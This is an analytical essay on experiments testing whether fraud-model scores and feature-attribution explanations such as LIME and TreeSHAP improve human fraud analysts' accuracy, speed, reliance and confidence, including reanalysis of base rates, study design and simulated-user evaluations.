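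However, something other than the share of fraud must explain why the score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. In the first experiment, analysts had lower recall and a higher false positive rate with the score than with data only, so their accuracy would be lower at any share of fraud. The reweighted gap is 4.9 points against the score. In the second experiment, both rates were better with the score, so it would improve accuracy at any share of fraud.

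### Approving every order would have been more accurate

With 15 percent fraud, a reviewer who approved every transaction would be right about 85 percent of the time. The analysts were less accurate than this in every condition of the second experiment, where their best result was 83.2 percent with LIME. The reweighted figures from the first experiment are all below 85 percent too.

In every condition of the second experiment, fewer than half of the orders counted as declined were fraudulent, so declining them lowered accuracy overall. It still made business sense to decline them, because a missed fraud costs this merchant far more than a wrongly declined order. The analysts' PDR was always below the roughly 13 percent that would result from approving every order if all orders had the same price.

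At this base rate, analysts can therefore raise accuracy just by declining fewer orders, and with the score they declined 17.0 percent instead of 22.4 percent. If they had reached the lower rate by approving a random selection of the orders they had declined, accuracy would have risen by about 2 points and recall would have dropped. But recall stayed at 49 percent, so most of the 5.6-point gain must come from better decisions about which orders to decline.

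Applying the merchant's costs to the first experiment also puts it on the same scale as the second. With 15 percent fraud and equal prices, the first experiment's error rates would give a PDR of about 11.6 percent with data only, 13.8 percent with the score, and 11.5 to 12.4 percent with explanations. The score condition would have been slightly worse for the merchant than approving everything. Changing the measure from accuracy to PDR does not resolve the conflict over the score, although Amarasinghe and colleagues list that change among the reasons the conclusions differ.

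### What the analysts expected

Reweighting assumes that people keep the same error rates when the share of fraud changes, but they may not. Psychologists have found that when targets such as tumours on scans or weapons in luggage are rare, people miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, this happens largely because people demand more evidence before they report a target. *You shall not pass* describes a similar pattern in checks for fake identity documents, where people miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare.

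People can form these expectations without being told whether each answer was right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of expert and novice observers, reviews earlier work in which the effect appeared without feedback as long as people knew how common the target was. Fraud analysts know from their daily work how common fraud is. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected little fraud may have done worse on a sample that was half fraudulent.

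The decline rates support this suggestion. With data only, the analysts declined 25 percent of the orders in the first experiment and 22 percent in the second, although the first sample contained about three times as much fraud. They may have carried over their usual sense of how many orders to decline. Someone who declines a quarter of the orders in a sample that is half fraudulent can catch at most half of the fraud. In a sample with 15 percent fraud, the same decline rate would be enough to catch all of it.

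This habit would explain why data-only recall was higher in the second experiment than in the first (49 percent compared with 36), and why the false positive rate was too (18.7 percent compared with 15.7). When there is less fraud to find, people can keep the number of refusals steady only by requiring less evidence to decline an order, which raises both rates.

In the score condition, analysts' expectations about the amount of fraud cannot explain the difference between the experiments just by making their standard stricter or looser. Such a change would move recall and the false positive rate in the same direction, but recall rose from 25 percent in the first experiment to 49 percent in the second, while the false positive rate fell from 20 to 12 percent. The analysts therefore separated fraudulent from legitimate orders much better in the second experiment.

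### Escalation, practice and chance

Analysts could escalate doubtful orders only in the second experiment, where the published accuracy appears to count every escalation as correct. This favours the data-only condition, which had the most escalations. The option to escalate did not create the score's advantage. Even if analysts would have judged every escalated order correctly with data only and every one wrongly with the score, accuracy would still be 80.0 percent with the score and 76.6 percent with data only.

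It does account for some of the remaining difference in recall. With TreeSHAP, the analysts themselves declined 23 of 73 frauds, or 31.5 percent, nearly the same as the 31.1 percent in the first experiment.

Jesus and colleagues suggest that the harm may have come from the uncertainty of scores in the review band. This cannot explain why the two experiments disagree either, because both used the same band and the same model.

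Practice is a more plausible explanation. In the first experiment, each analyst reviewed only about 65 orders with a score but no explanation, and these were the first orders in the experiment that showed them a score. They then reviewed about 300 more with both a score and an explanation. By the start of the second experiment, each analyst had reviewed roughly 360 of this merchant's orders with a score.

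Both sets of results show the pattern that would be expected if the analysts needed time to learn what a score of 560 means for this merchant. Their accuracy would drop when the score first appeared and recover during the explanation stage, whether or not the explanations helped. In the second experiment, they would benefit from the score at once, and explanations would bring no further gain.

However, the analysts were experienced users of the system before the first experiment, so scores were probably not new to them. It is also hard to learn how to use a score without finding out which decisions were wrong. In the later study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, people became faster but not more accurate as they reviewed more cases. The odds of a correct decision were slightly lower with more exposure, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

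Chance alone may explain much of the conflict. Judging by the published percentages, the score condition of the first experiment has only 196 usable reviews. The reweighted fall of 4.9 points has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to sampling) of about 4.7 points, so a fall this large could easily occur even if the score had no effect. The rise of 5.6 points in the second experiment has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

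| Effect of the score on accuracy | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, reweighted to 15% fraud | −4.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Second experiment | +5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Difference between the experiments | 10.5 points | 5.4 points |

After reweighting, the difference is 10.5 points, with a standard error of 5.4 and a p-value of about 0.05. Without reweighting, it is 16.6 points, with a p-value of about 0.003. The different base rates therefore make a mild conflict look much stronger. The calculation also treats the reviews as independent, so it overstates how certain the remaining conflict is.

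Another result from the first experiment is just as uncertain. Jesus and colleagues measured how often the analysts made the same decision about the same order. Pairs of analysts agreed 77 percent of the time with data only and 63 percent with the score. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, fell from 0.41 to −0.02. This drop is weak evidence that each analyst read the score in a different way, because the percentages fit a set of only ten shared orders in each condition. That would make 30 pairs of decisions, of which 23 matched with data only and 19 with the score. The researchers suspect that the set was too small.

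If both experiments measure the same effect, one can average their estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. The score then raises accuracy by about 3 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to +7. By the same calculation, explanations, averaged over the three methods, raise accuracy by about 1.4 points compared with the score alone, with an interval from −1.5 to +4.3. The second experiment has most of the weight in both averages because it was larger. The same three analysts took part in both experiments, so the combined figures describe only them at best.

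### Data only always came first

Both experiments used the same fixed order of data only, then score, then explanations. Among the explanations, the second experiment showed TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. There is a good argument for starting with data only, because analysts who had already seen explanations might remember which features the model relies on during a later data-only stage.

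The cost is that the effect of the information and the effect of its place in the sequence are inseparable. For the score, the observed difference is

$$\text{score} - \text{data only} = \underbrace{\tau}_{\text{effect of the score}} + \underbrace{\pi_2 - \pi_1}_{\text{effect of coming second, not first}}$$

Each experiment gives one number for the left side of the equation, and no amount of extra data would show how to divide it. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned orders to conditions, which balances the difficulty of the orders but not the state of the analysts.

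The speed result is the most vulnerable to this problem. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues estimate that median review time fell by about a fifth for each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of cases a person had seen, or about 15 percent for each doubling if the logarithm is natural. Most of their participants were not fraud analysts and had more to learn, but an effect half as strong would still explain a good part of the 25 percent speedup seen with the score in the first experiment.

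The analysts took longer with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, even though they had more experience by then. If practice was still making them faster, the explanations slowed them down more than the measurements show. Fatigue or boredom, both possible over 3,500 reviews, would have made the measured delay longer than the true one.

Earlier stages can also change the standard people apply later. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which a short block with feedback and many targets made people more willing to report targets in the next block, where targets were rare. Researchers can't check for this kind of carry-over when the stages come in a fixed order. The rise in approvals during the second experiment might be carry-over or a response to what was on the screen.

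### Three analysts

In response to criticism of their small group, Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the three analysts were everyone on the partner's internal staff with expertise in e-commerce fraud, so no others were available for this deployment. They also argue that using three analysts does not invalidate their conclusions, because the slowdown from explanations remained when their regressions controlled for the analyst.

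The reply is fair if the question is whether this team should see explanations. It does not answer whether fraud analysts in general would respond the same way. Controlling for the analyst removes the fact that one person is usually slower than another. It cannot reveal how a fourth analyst would react to a TreeSHAP list. If the effect of explanations varies from person to person, the uncertainty about the average effect in the profession is roughly

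$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{review}}^2}{N}}$$

where $A$ is the number of analysts, $N$ is the number of reviews, $\sigma_{\text{person}}$ is how much the effect varies between people, and $\sigma_{\text{review}}$ stands for the noise in single reviews. More reviews shrink only the second term.

In an invented case, TreeSHAP slows the three analysts down by 6, 16 and 26 seconds, each measured perfectly. The average is 16 seconds, as in the experiment. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average across the profession would run from a speed-up of 9 seconds to a slowdown of 41, because three people give little information about how much analysts differ. Even if explanations slowed down all three analysts, a test that counts only the direction of each change would give a p-value of 0.25, since three fair coins all land on the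 same side a quarter of the time.

Amarasinghe and colleagues plot results for each of the three analysts, who differ most in decision time and not significantly in PDR. They do not report a separate estimate of the slowdown for each analyst, which would be the most useful figure for judging how far the slowdown might apply to others.

All three also worked with one merchant, one model and one interface. An analyst in their first month might gain more from a list of suspicious features than someone who already knows where to look. Amarasinghe and colleagues name this as a question for future work.

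### An experiment that could separate the causes

The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues solves some of these problems. Participants reviewed cases with and without explanations in a randomised design, without knowing which version of SHAP they saw. The analysis used mixed-effects models, which treat the participants as a sample from a wider group and can adjust for how many cases each had already seen. But only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and the study was not designed to vary the share of cases that were fraudulent.

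A test of the conflict itself would have to vary the share of fraud on purpose. Half of the analysts could work on samples with 15 percent fraud and half on samples with 50 percent. Each would go through four conditions, and the sequence would differ between analysts:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data only | Score | Explanation | Placebo |
| 2 | Score | Placebo | Data only | Explanation |
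| 3 | Placebo | Explanation | Score | Data only |
| 4 | Explanation | Data only | Placebo | Score |

Every condition appears once in each position, so practice and fatigue affect all of them equally on average. Every condition also comes directly after each of the others exactly once, which spreads out the carry-over from one stage to the next. Only the first stage compares analysts who have seen no other condition.

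To test the effect of escalation, researchers could ask analysts to approve or decline each order first and then say whether they would escalate it. They could then calculate the results with and without the option from the same reviews. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose a training period before each condition, followed by a performance review, because analysts at work regularly learn which of their decisions were wrong. The training and review would show whether analysts need feedback to make good use of a score.

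Each possible cause would produce different results. If the share of fraud is responsible, the score should lower accuracy in samples with 50 percent fraud and raise it in samples with 15 percent, even after reweighting. If inexperience with the score is responsible, the harm should appear mainly in analysts' first few dozen orders with a score and then fade, at both shares of fraud. If the first result was due to chance, the score should help about equally regardless of the share of fraud or analysts' experience with it.

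An experiment with about 600 reviews for each combination of condition and fraud share would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a reversal as large as the 10.5 points between the two experiments, at the same significance threshold of 0.10. It would need 4,800 reviews in total, compared with 3,500 in the second experiment. With 24 analysts, each would spend about two and a half hours reviewing at 45 seconds per order, plus the training. This assumes that analysts respond to the score in broadly similar ways. If they do not, the experiment would need more analysts, because longer sessions with the same 24 would not be enough.

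## Reliance, confidence and what the analysts said

Reliance has to be measured separately from accuracy, because accuracy figures show how often the analysts were right but not how they used the score. An analyst who declines a fraudulent order may have followed a high score, or may have distrusted the delivery address before looking at the score. The difference matters to a merchant, who gains nothing from a review by an analyst who only follows the score, or from showing the score to one who ignores it.

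### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measures compare a person's final decision with the advice. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this approach in ten. Its weakness is that people can agree with wrong advice without relying on it, if they would have made the same mistake unaided.

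Ten studies used a method that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. People first decide alone, then see the advice and decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that count:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
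| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

If the first decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it, so these cases drop out. Two ratios summarise the rest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates their definitions, which amount to

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

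$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{over-reliance}}$$

Relative AI reliance is the share of initial mistakes that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first decisions that they keep when the advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100 percent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance.

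Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders this way, with advice that says "approve" or "decline":

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First decision right | 60 orders | 10 orders |
| First decision wrong | 20 orders | 10 orders |

The analyst corrects 12 of the 20 mistakes that the advice could have fixed, so relative AI reliance is 60 percent. The analyst also keeps 7 of the 10 correct decisions that the advice contradicted, so relative self-reliance is 70 percent. Accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, slightly below the 80 percent that the analyst would have reached by always copying the advice. Choosing the right side in every disagreement would have given 90 percent.

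The same analyst's final decisions agreed with 13 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, but in 10 of those 13 cases the analyst had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. The simpler measure counts all 13, which makes the analyst look badly over-reliant.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a person's recorded first decision to calculate the best results they could get by combining their own prediction with the AI's. Researchers can then compare the person's actual results with that benchmark.

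Analysing right and wrong advice separately can also change how a result should be interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the paper warns against reading this gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

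### What the fraud experiments could not measure

Neither experiment with fraud analysts recorded a decision before the analyst saw the score, and no analyst reviewed the same order both with and without it. The results can therefore show that decisions differed on average between conditions, but not which decisions the score changed.

Even if an analyst's first decision had been recorded, there would have been no advice to compare it with, because a score in the review band does not classify the transaction as fraudulent or legitimate.

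Researchers could choose a cut-off within the band afterwards and treat scores above it as advice to decline, but the right cut-off depends on the goal. Approving an order with a 30 percent chance of fraud would count as overruling the model under a cut-off based on money, but as following it under one based on accuracy.

Asking for two decisions would also have changed the task, because an analyst who has to decide before seeing the score cannot use it to work faster. Speed was one of the two things the merchant cared about. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more steps, and 20 relied on lay participants, for whom speed at a real job is not at stake.

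### How closely decisions followed the score

The most direct evidence on reliance comes from Martin and colleagues' reanalysis of the second experiment. They tested how well the model score alone predicted whether an analyst would treat an order as fraudulent. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen order treated as fraudulent has a higher score than a randomly chosen order that was not. An AUC of 0.5 means the score does not help predict the decision. If all three analysts had declined every order above one fixed score and no others, the AUC would be 1.

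| Condition | AUC of the model score |
|---|---|
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 0.734 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 0.703 |
| Score and LIME | 0.695 |

The analysts' decisions tended to follow the score but often departed from it, so they were clearly not applying a simple cut-off. The differences between the three methods are no larger than the sampling error expected with about 60 to 80 declined orders in each condition.

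An AUC of 0.7 does not prove that the analysts relied on the score. The model and the analysts both had the transaction details, and a day-old account, for example, can raise the score and an analyst's suspicion independently. The data-only condition, where analysts could not see the score, could show how much of the association comes from this overlap. If the score predicted their decisions just as well there, seeing it would have added little. Martin and colleagues give figures only for the three conditions with explanations, so this comparison is missing.

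### Agreement between the analysts

If a score or an explanation pushes everybody in the same direction, people who see it should agree with one another more often. In the first experiment, Jesus and colleagues tested this on the orders that all three analysts reviewed. Fleiss' kappa, their measure of agreement, corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

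Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of decisions that match, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share that would match if people approved and declined at their usual rates without looking at the order. The correction is large in fraud review because most decisions are approvals. In the score condition, 77 percent of decisions were approvals, and two people approving at random at that rate would agree on nearly 65 percent of orders. The analysts agreed on 63 percent, so kappa was just below zero.

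| Condition | Matching pairs | Fleiss' kappa | Smallest shared set that fits | Unanimous orders in that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.7% | 0.41 | 20 | 13 |
| Score | 63.3% | −0.02 | 20 | 9 |
| Score and LIME | 84.6% | 0.53 | 13 | 10 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 69.2% | 0.30 | 13 | 7 |
| Score and SHAP | 64.1% | 0.15 | 13 | 6 |

The last two columns are an inference from the published percentages. When three people each approve or decline an order, either all three pairs match or exactly one does. If $u$ of $n$ shared orders are unanimous, the share of matching pairs is therefore

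$$\bar{P} = \frac{3u + (n-u)}{3n} = \frac{n + 2u}{3n}$$

For data only and the score, this gives the published percentages only if $n$ is a multiple of 20. Ten orders would not work, because the percentages would require 23 and 19 matching pairs out of 30, and with ten orders the number of matching pairs must be even. For the explanation methods, $n$ has to be a multiple of 13. Jesus and colleagues put the shared orders at about an eighth of each sample, which would be 25 of 200 and about 38 of 300. The closest multiples are 20 and 39, so the shared sets for the explanation methods may have been three times as large as assumed in the table.

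The fall in kappa from 0.41 to about zero results from four orders, in a set of 20, on which one analyst disagreed with the other two. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.2. The researchers also note that, because so few orders were declined, each disagreement about a suspected fraud had a large effect on kappa.

LIME's high agreement is more likely to be real. The p-value for the difference from SHAP is about 0.11 if the sets had 13 orders and about 0.005 if they had 39, before correcting for multiple comparisons. LIME listed much the same features from order to order, which may have given the analysts fewer new details to disagree about. They may also have learned to skip the list, but that would not explain why they agreed with each other more than when they saw only the score.

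These results don't show whether the analysts relied on the right information. Three analysts would also agree if they all misread an explanation in the same way, and accuracy with LIME did not differ significantly from accuracy with the other methods.

### What the analysts thought of the explanations

In the first experiment, the analysts rated three statements after every order with an explanation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

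| Statement | Difference between the three methods |
|---|---|
| The explanation covered all the relevant information | Not significant (p = 0.238) |
| It helped me decide faster | Significant (p < 0.001); LIME differed from both other methods |
| It was useful for making a decision | Significant overall (p < 0.01), but not between any two methods |

LIME did worst on speed. TreeInterpreter received the most positive answers, especially on usefulness. Many answers were neutral, and hardly any were at either end of the scale, so the analysts don't seem to have felt strongly about any of the methods.

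The analysts' impression of speed matches the average review times, which were longest with LIME and shortest with TreeInterpreter. The p-values left open the possibility that a typical review was fastest with LIME, but the analysts' ratings better fit the researchers' interpretation that TreeInterpreter was faster.

The researchers suggest that LIME's lists varied too little, which is plausible, but no statement on the questionnaire was about variety. The analysts gave no ratings in the data-only and score conditions, so the ratings show how the three methods compare but not whether the analysts felt better off with an explanation than without one.

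### Confidence without better decisions

Amarasinghe and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment by asking the same two questions in all seven conditions. Analysts answered "How confident are you in your classification?" on a scale from 1 (not confident) to 5 (I'm sure). They answered "Did you have enough information to make a decision?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (absolutely), and the researchers took a 4 or 5 to mean high-quality information.

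| Condition | Decisions rated "I'm sure" | Information rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 43% |
| Score | 24% | 54% |
| Score and a real explanation | Over 10 points higher than with the score | About 10 points higher than with the score |
| Score and a placebo explanation | About the same as with the score | Lower than with data only |

The score doubled the share of decisions that the analysts were sure about. Some of this extra confidence was justified, since the score also made them more accurate. Real explanations raised confidence further (p < 0.001) and may also have raised the analysts' ratings of the information (p < 0.06), but they did not significantly change accuracy, PDR or escalations compared with the score alone.

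Both ratings rose from stage to stage, so the analysts may have grown more comfortable as the experiment went on. But the placebo conditions came last, when the analysts had the most practice, and confidence fell back to roughly the level of the score condition, so growing comfort probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

Analysts were less likely to say they had enough information in the placebo conditions than with transaction data alone, even though the placebo conditions gave them the same data plus the score. They were probably judging the list on the screen rather than all the information available to them.

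These answers also show that the analysts read the lists closely enough to notice when the content was useless. It is therefore less likely that explanations failed to improve decisions because the analysts ignored them. The analysts felt better informed with good lists and worse informed with bad ones, but their results were similar with both.

Higher confidence can be consistent with appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the analysts were right more often when they said they were sure. Averages for whole conditions don't show whether they were, because the extra "I'm sure" ratings could have been for correct decisions, wrong ones or both.

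Other studies have found a similar gap between people's confidence and their performance. Chen and Talwalkar describe a parallel project in which participants did a simplified version of matching submitted papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw text highlighted by standard explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions than people without them. In the later study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several versions of SHAP also raised confidence but not accuracy.

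Self-reports are only a moderate guide even to whether people follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted and intended to depend on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. A low trust rating can also go with careful work. People who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence, and one participant said they had to check the system's claims because they distrusted it.

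### What the analysts said in interviews

After the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed all three analysts about how they saw the explanations, how they balanced speed against correctness, and how the experiment differed from their daily work. The analysts said the lack of feedback on their decisions was an important difference.

Martin and colleagues also spoke to the analysts to find out whether the explanations listed the features the analysts considered important. Each analyst used a spreadsheet to score every feature from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (most important) for each of several possible reasons for a decision, such as a suspicious address. The researchers then averaged these scores over the six features in each explanation.

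| Method | Average importance, reasons to suspect fraud | Average importance, reasons to consider an order legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 2.21 | 1.28 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.15 | 1.22 |
| LIME | 2.05 | 1.22 |

For fraudulent orders, the lists contained features that the analysts considered moderately important, and the three methods scored similarly. The scores were much lower for legitimate orders. The analysts explained that when nothing is wrong with an order, all features matter about equally. About 85 percent of the orders in the review band are legitimate, so most of the six-feature lists highlight details that the analysts would not single out.

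The analysts interviewed by Amarasinghe and colleagues proposed two main improvements, one of which was more context around the feature attributions, such as how the highlighted features had matched past decisions, so that they could build trust over time. A feature attribution shows what moved the model's score, but an analyst can confirm that an account is a day old without learning whether that is a good reason to suspect this customer.

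To rely on explanations appropriately, analysts need something close to this kind of track record. An analyst who knew that a red line about differing addresses had usually appeared on genuine gift orders would have reason to discount it. The analysts in the experiment saw thousands of red and green lines but did not find out which ones had been right.

The other suggested improvement was to use the explanations to change the interface, so that the analysts could focus on the relevant information and save time. In the experiment, the explanation was an extra list to read. A layout that highlighted the details behind the score might avoid some of the delay the lists caused, but neither experiment tested one.

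## Whether the explanations contained anything useful: the 2023 simulation

An explanation may fail to improve an analyst's decisions because it contains no information about fraud beyond the transaction details and the score. It may also fail because the analyst, who spends less than a minute on most orders, does not use the additional information it contains. In the first case a company should look for a different kind of explanation, and in the second it should change the display or train its staff.

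Amarasinghe and colleagues lean towards the first reason. They suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts and the explanations added items to the screen without adding useful information. Their experiment could not test this, because it measured what the analysts decided, not what they could have decided with the same information.

### Replacing the analyst with a model

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed a way to measure the information separately from its use. They call it simulated user evaluation, or SimEvals, and it has three steps:

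1. Build a dataset in which each row holds exactly what a participant would see, together with the correct answer.
2. Train a machine-learning model on some of the rows to predict the answer.
3. Test the model on the remaining rows.

Researchers train a model on the information in each version of the screen. If the model predicts fraud better with the SHAP lists than without them, the lists contain usable information. The result does not depend on an analyst's attention, because the model processes every item in every row.

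In one of their tests, the task was to say whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise the price a pricing model gave it. After 1,000 training examples, the simulation was right 99.7 percent of the time with LIME explanations, 64.9 percent with SHAP and 60.3 percent with no explanation. Chen and colleagues then gave the task to online workers, 20 for each version, who were right 69.4 percent of the time with LIME, 41.4 percent with SHAP and 48.6 percent with no explanation. LIME gave the highest accuracy in both cases, but the simulation was 30 points more accurate with it than the workers were. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to consider only statistically significant differences between simulations, and not to treat a simulation's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy.

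The furniture questions came from many different pricing models, so an explanation could reveal something about the model that people couldn't work out from the item's measurements and price. Fraud analysts are judging the order itself, and its details are already on their screens.

### The simulation of fraud review

Martin and colleagues applied the simulation method to the second experiment with fraud analysts. They trained one simulation for each explanation method on 1,000 transactions and tested it on the 500 that the analysts had reviewed with that method. Each simulation received the transaction details, the score and the explanation, given as a row of numbers with zeros for every feature outside the top six. Another simulation received no explanation. After trying 12 settings, the team chose random forests. They seem to have chosen them using the same transactions as in the final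 test, which would make all the simulations look slightly better than they were.

They measured performance with PDR, for which lower is better. For comparison, the table includes the PDR of the merchant's fraud model deciding alone.

| Simulation | PDR of the fraud model alone | PDR of the simulation | 90% interval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 5.4 to 8.7% | 30% |
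| Score and TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 5.2 to 10.5% | 26% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 6.1 to 13.1% | 37% |
| Score, no explanation | 13.3% | 9.7% | 4.7 to 12.7% | 27% |

The intervals overlap, and Martin and colleagues conclude that no explanation method beat the simulation without explanations. This matches the result for the analysts.

As with the analysts' results, the order of the methods means little, because each method had different test transactions. To adjust for this, the last column of the table shows how much each simulation reduced the fraud model's PDR. LIME reduced it the most, and TreeSHAP reduced it by the same amount as the simulation without explanations.

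The samples were also small. Combining the published intervals gives a rough 90 percent interval for the difference between TreeInterpreter and no explanation, from a reduction of 6.9 points to an increase of 1.7. The same calculation for the analysts gave a narrower interval, so the simulation was less precise than the experiment it was meant to check.

The simulation could have been larger and tested every method on the same orders, since the merchant's dataset held roughly 34,000 transactions in the review band. Martin and colleagues used the orders the analysts had reviewed to keep the two studies comparable, and they had no explanations for the orders from the score condition.

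### Whether the simulation copied the score

A simulation could do fairly well by ignoring everything except the score and flagging every order above some cut-off. Its performance would then not show whether the explanations were useful. Martin and colleagues call this parroting and argue that it did not happen, because every simulation with an explanation had a lower PDR than the fraud model alone.

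The improvement over the fraud model may not have come from the explanations, because the simulation without them also beat the model by a similar proportion. Some of the improvement could have come from the score, if the simulations had learned a better cut-off than the one used for the fraud model.

### Information that the analysts did not use

Martin and colleagues also published how often the simulations and the analysts agreed on individual orders. Adding up the three explanation conditions gives the following shares of fraud, leaving out the 43 orders that the analysts escalated:

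| | Simulation predicted legitimate | Simulation predicted fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst approved | 83 of 1,103 (8%) | 54 of 145 (37%) |
| Analyst declined | 13 of 119 (11%) | 58 of 88 (66%) |

Analysts approved 145 orders that the simulations flagged, and 37 percent of these were fraudulent. They declined 119 orders that the simulations passed, of which 11 percent were fraudulent. For this merchant, declining an order costs less on average than approving it once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21 percent. The simulations' decisions were therefore cheaper on average where they differed from the analysts'.

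Across all orders, including escalated ones, the simulations flagged 123 of the 223 frauds, along with 130 legitimate orders. The analysts declined 71 frauds and 136 legitimate orders, and escalated another 15 frauds. The data clearly contained information that the analysts did not use to make better decisions.

It is less clear whether any of this information came from the explanations. If the transaction details and the score had contained all of it, the simulation without explanations should also have beaten the analysts, but its PDR of 9.7 percent was no better than their 9.2 percent. The attributions may therefore have helped the simulations, but the 9.7 percent figure is too uncertain to support that conclusion, with an interval from 4.7 to 12.7 percent.

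The analysts also knew things that the simulations missed. Of the orders that the simulations flagged, 66 percent of those the analysts declined were fraudulent, compared with 37 percent of those they approved. A reviewer who could combine both judgements would do better than one who relied on either alone.

### Hiding the transaction

Martin and colleagues then removed the transaction details and trained the simulations only on the score and the explanation. If those two held nearly all the useful information, analysts might save time by reading nothing else.

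| Method | PDR with transaction details | PDR without them |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 15.2% |

Only LIME became significantly worse without the details, which shows that its simulation had not simply been copying the score. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because each method had the same test orders in both versions.

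This is probably because LIME's lists were as repetitive as in the first experiment, drawing on only 31 features. Lists that hardly change from one order to the next cannot help much in telling the orders apart.

For TreeInterpreter, the transaction details seem to have been redundant, but perhaps only for a model trained on so little data. A thousand orders contain about 150 frauds, which are few examples for learning how more than 100 features relate to fraud. The merchant's model had far more data, and its score and attributions reflect some of what it learned. An experienced analyst can get more from the raw details than a small forest can.

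Martin and colleagues collected the ratings of feature importance described in the previous section to find out whether the shorter screen would suit the analysts. LIME's low average rating for suspected fraud is consistent with its poor result in the simulation, but its interval overlapped with those of the other two methods. The ratings only compare the three methods with one another, so they do not show whether the lists were more relevant than six random features. Because the ratings for legitimate orders were so low, Martin and colleagues call the evidence for the shorter screen mixed and say it would need a user study.

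### What an attribution can add

A feature attribution is the output of a calculation on the transaction and the model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove what this implies for an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how often every combination of details turns out to be fraud. Let $R$ be the best average result that such a person can achieve with the information in brackets. If the details include everything the model uses, then

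$$R(\text{details, score, explanation}) = R(\text{details, score}) = R(\text{details})$$

The proof is that anyone with the order's details and the model's output could in principle calculate the explanation, so receiving it cannot change what they believe about the order. LIME's random sampling doesn't change this, because the noise is unrelated to fraud.

The second equality means the score does not help the ideal decision-maker either. Yet the analysts in the second experiment were 5.6 points more accurate with the score. Real analysts do not know the exact probabilities and cannot weigh a hundred details in 45 seconds, so a summary can help them even if it contains nothing new in this strict sense.

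Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited decision-maker whom an explanation could help. One perceives the details only imprecisely, and can more easily learn how the explanation relates to the outcome than how the details do. The other forms correct beliefs but does not always act on them, and could use the explanation to judge when to trust the model. Both need some prior knowledge. For example, an analyst who doesn't know whether new accounts are risky cannot tell whether a red line about a new account makes sense.

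An explanation can also direct attention. Suppose an analyst overlooks that an order's two addresses differ, and a red line points it out. The line repeats information already on the screen, but it may still change the decision, especially if the analyst then recognises the second address as a hotel. A simulation cannot measure this benefit, because it always processes every column and has no information about hotels. Guo and colleagues make a similar criticism of Chen and colleagues' approach: a signal that predicts little by itself may be valuable if it leads people to make better use of what they know.

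The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the explanations helped them find parts of the transaction to focus on. Any such help was too small to show up in their decisions, which were about as good with the placebo lists.

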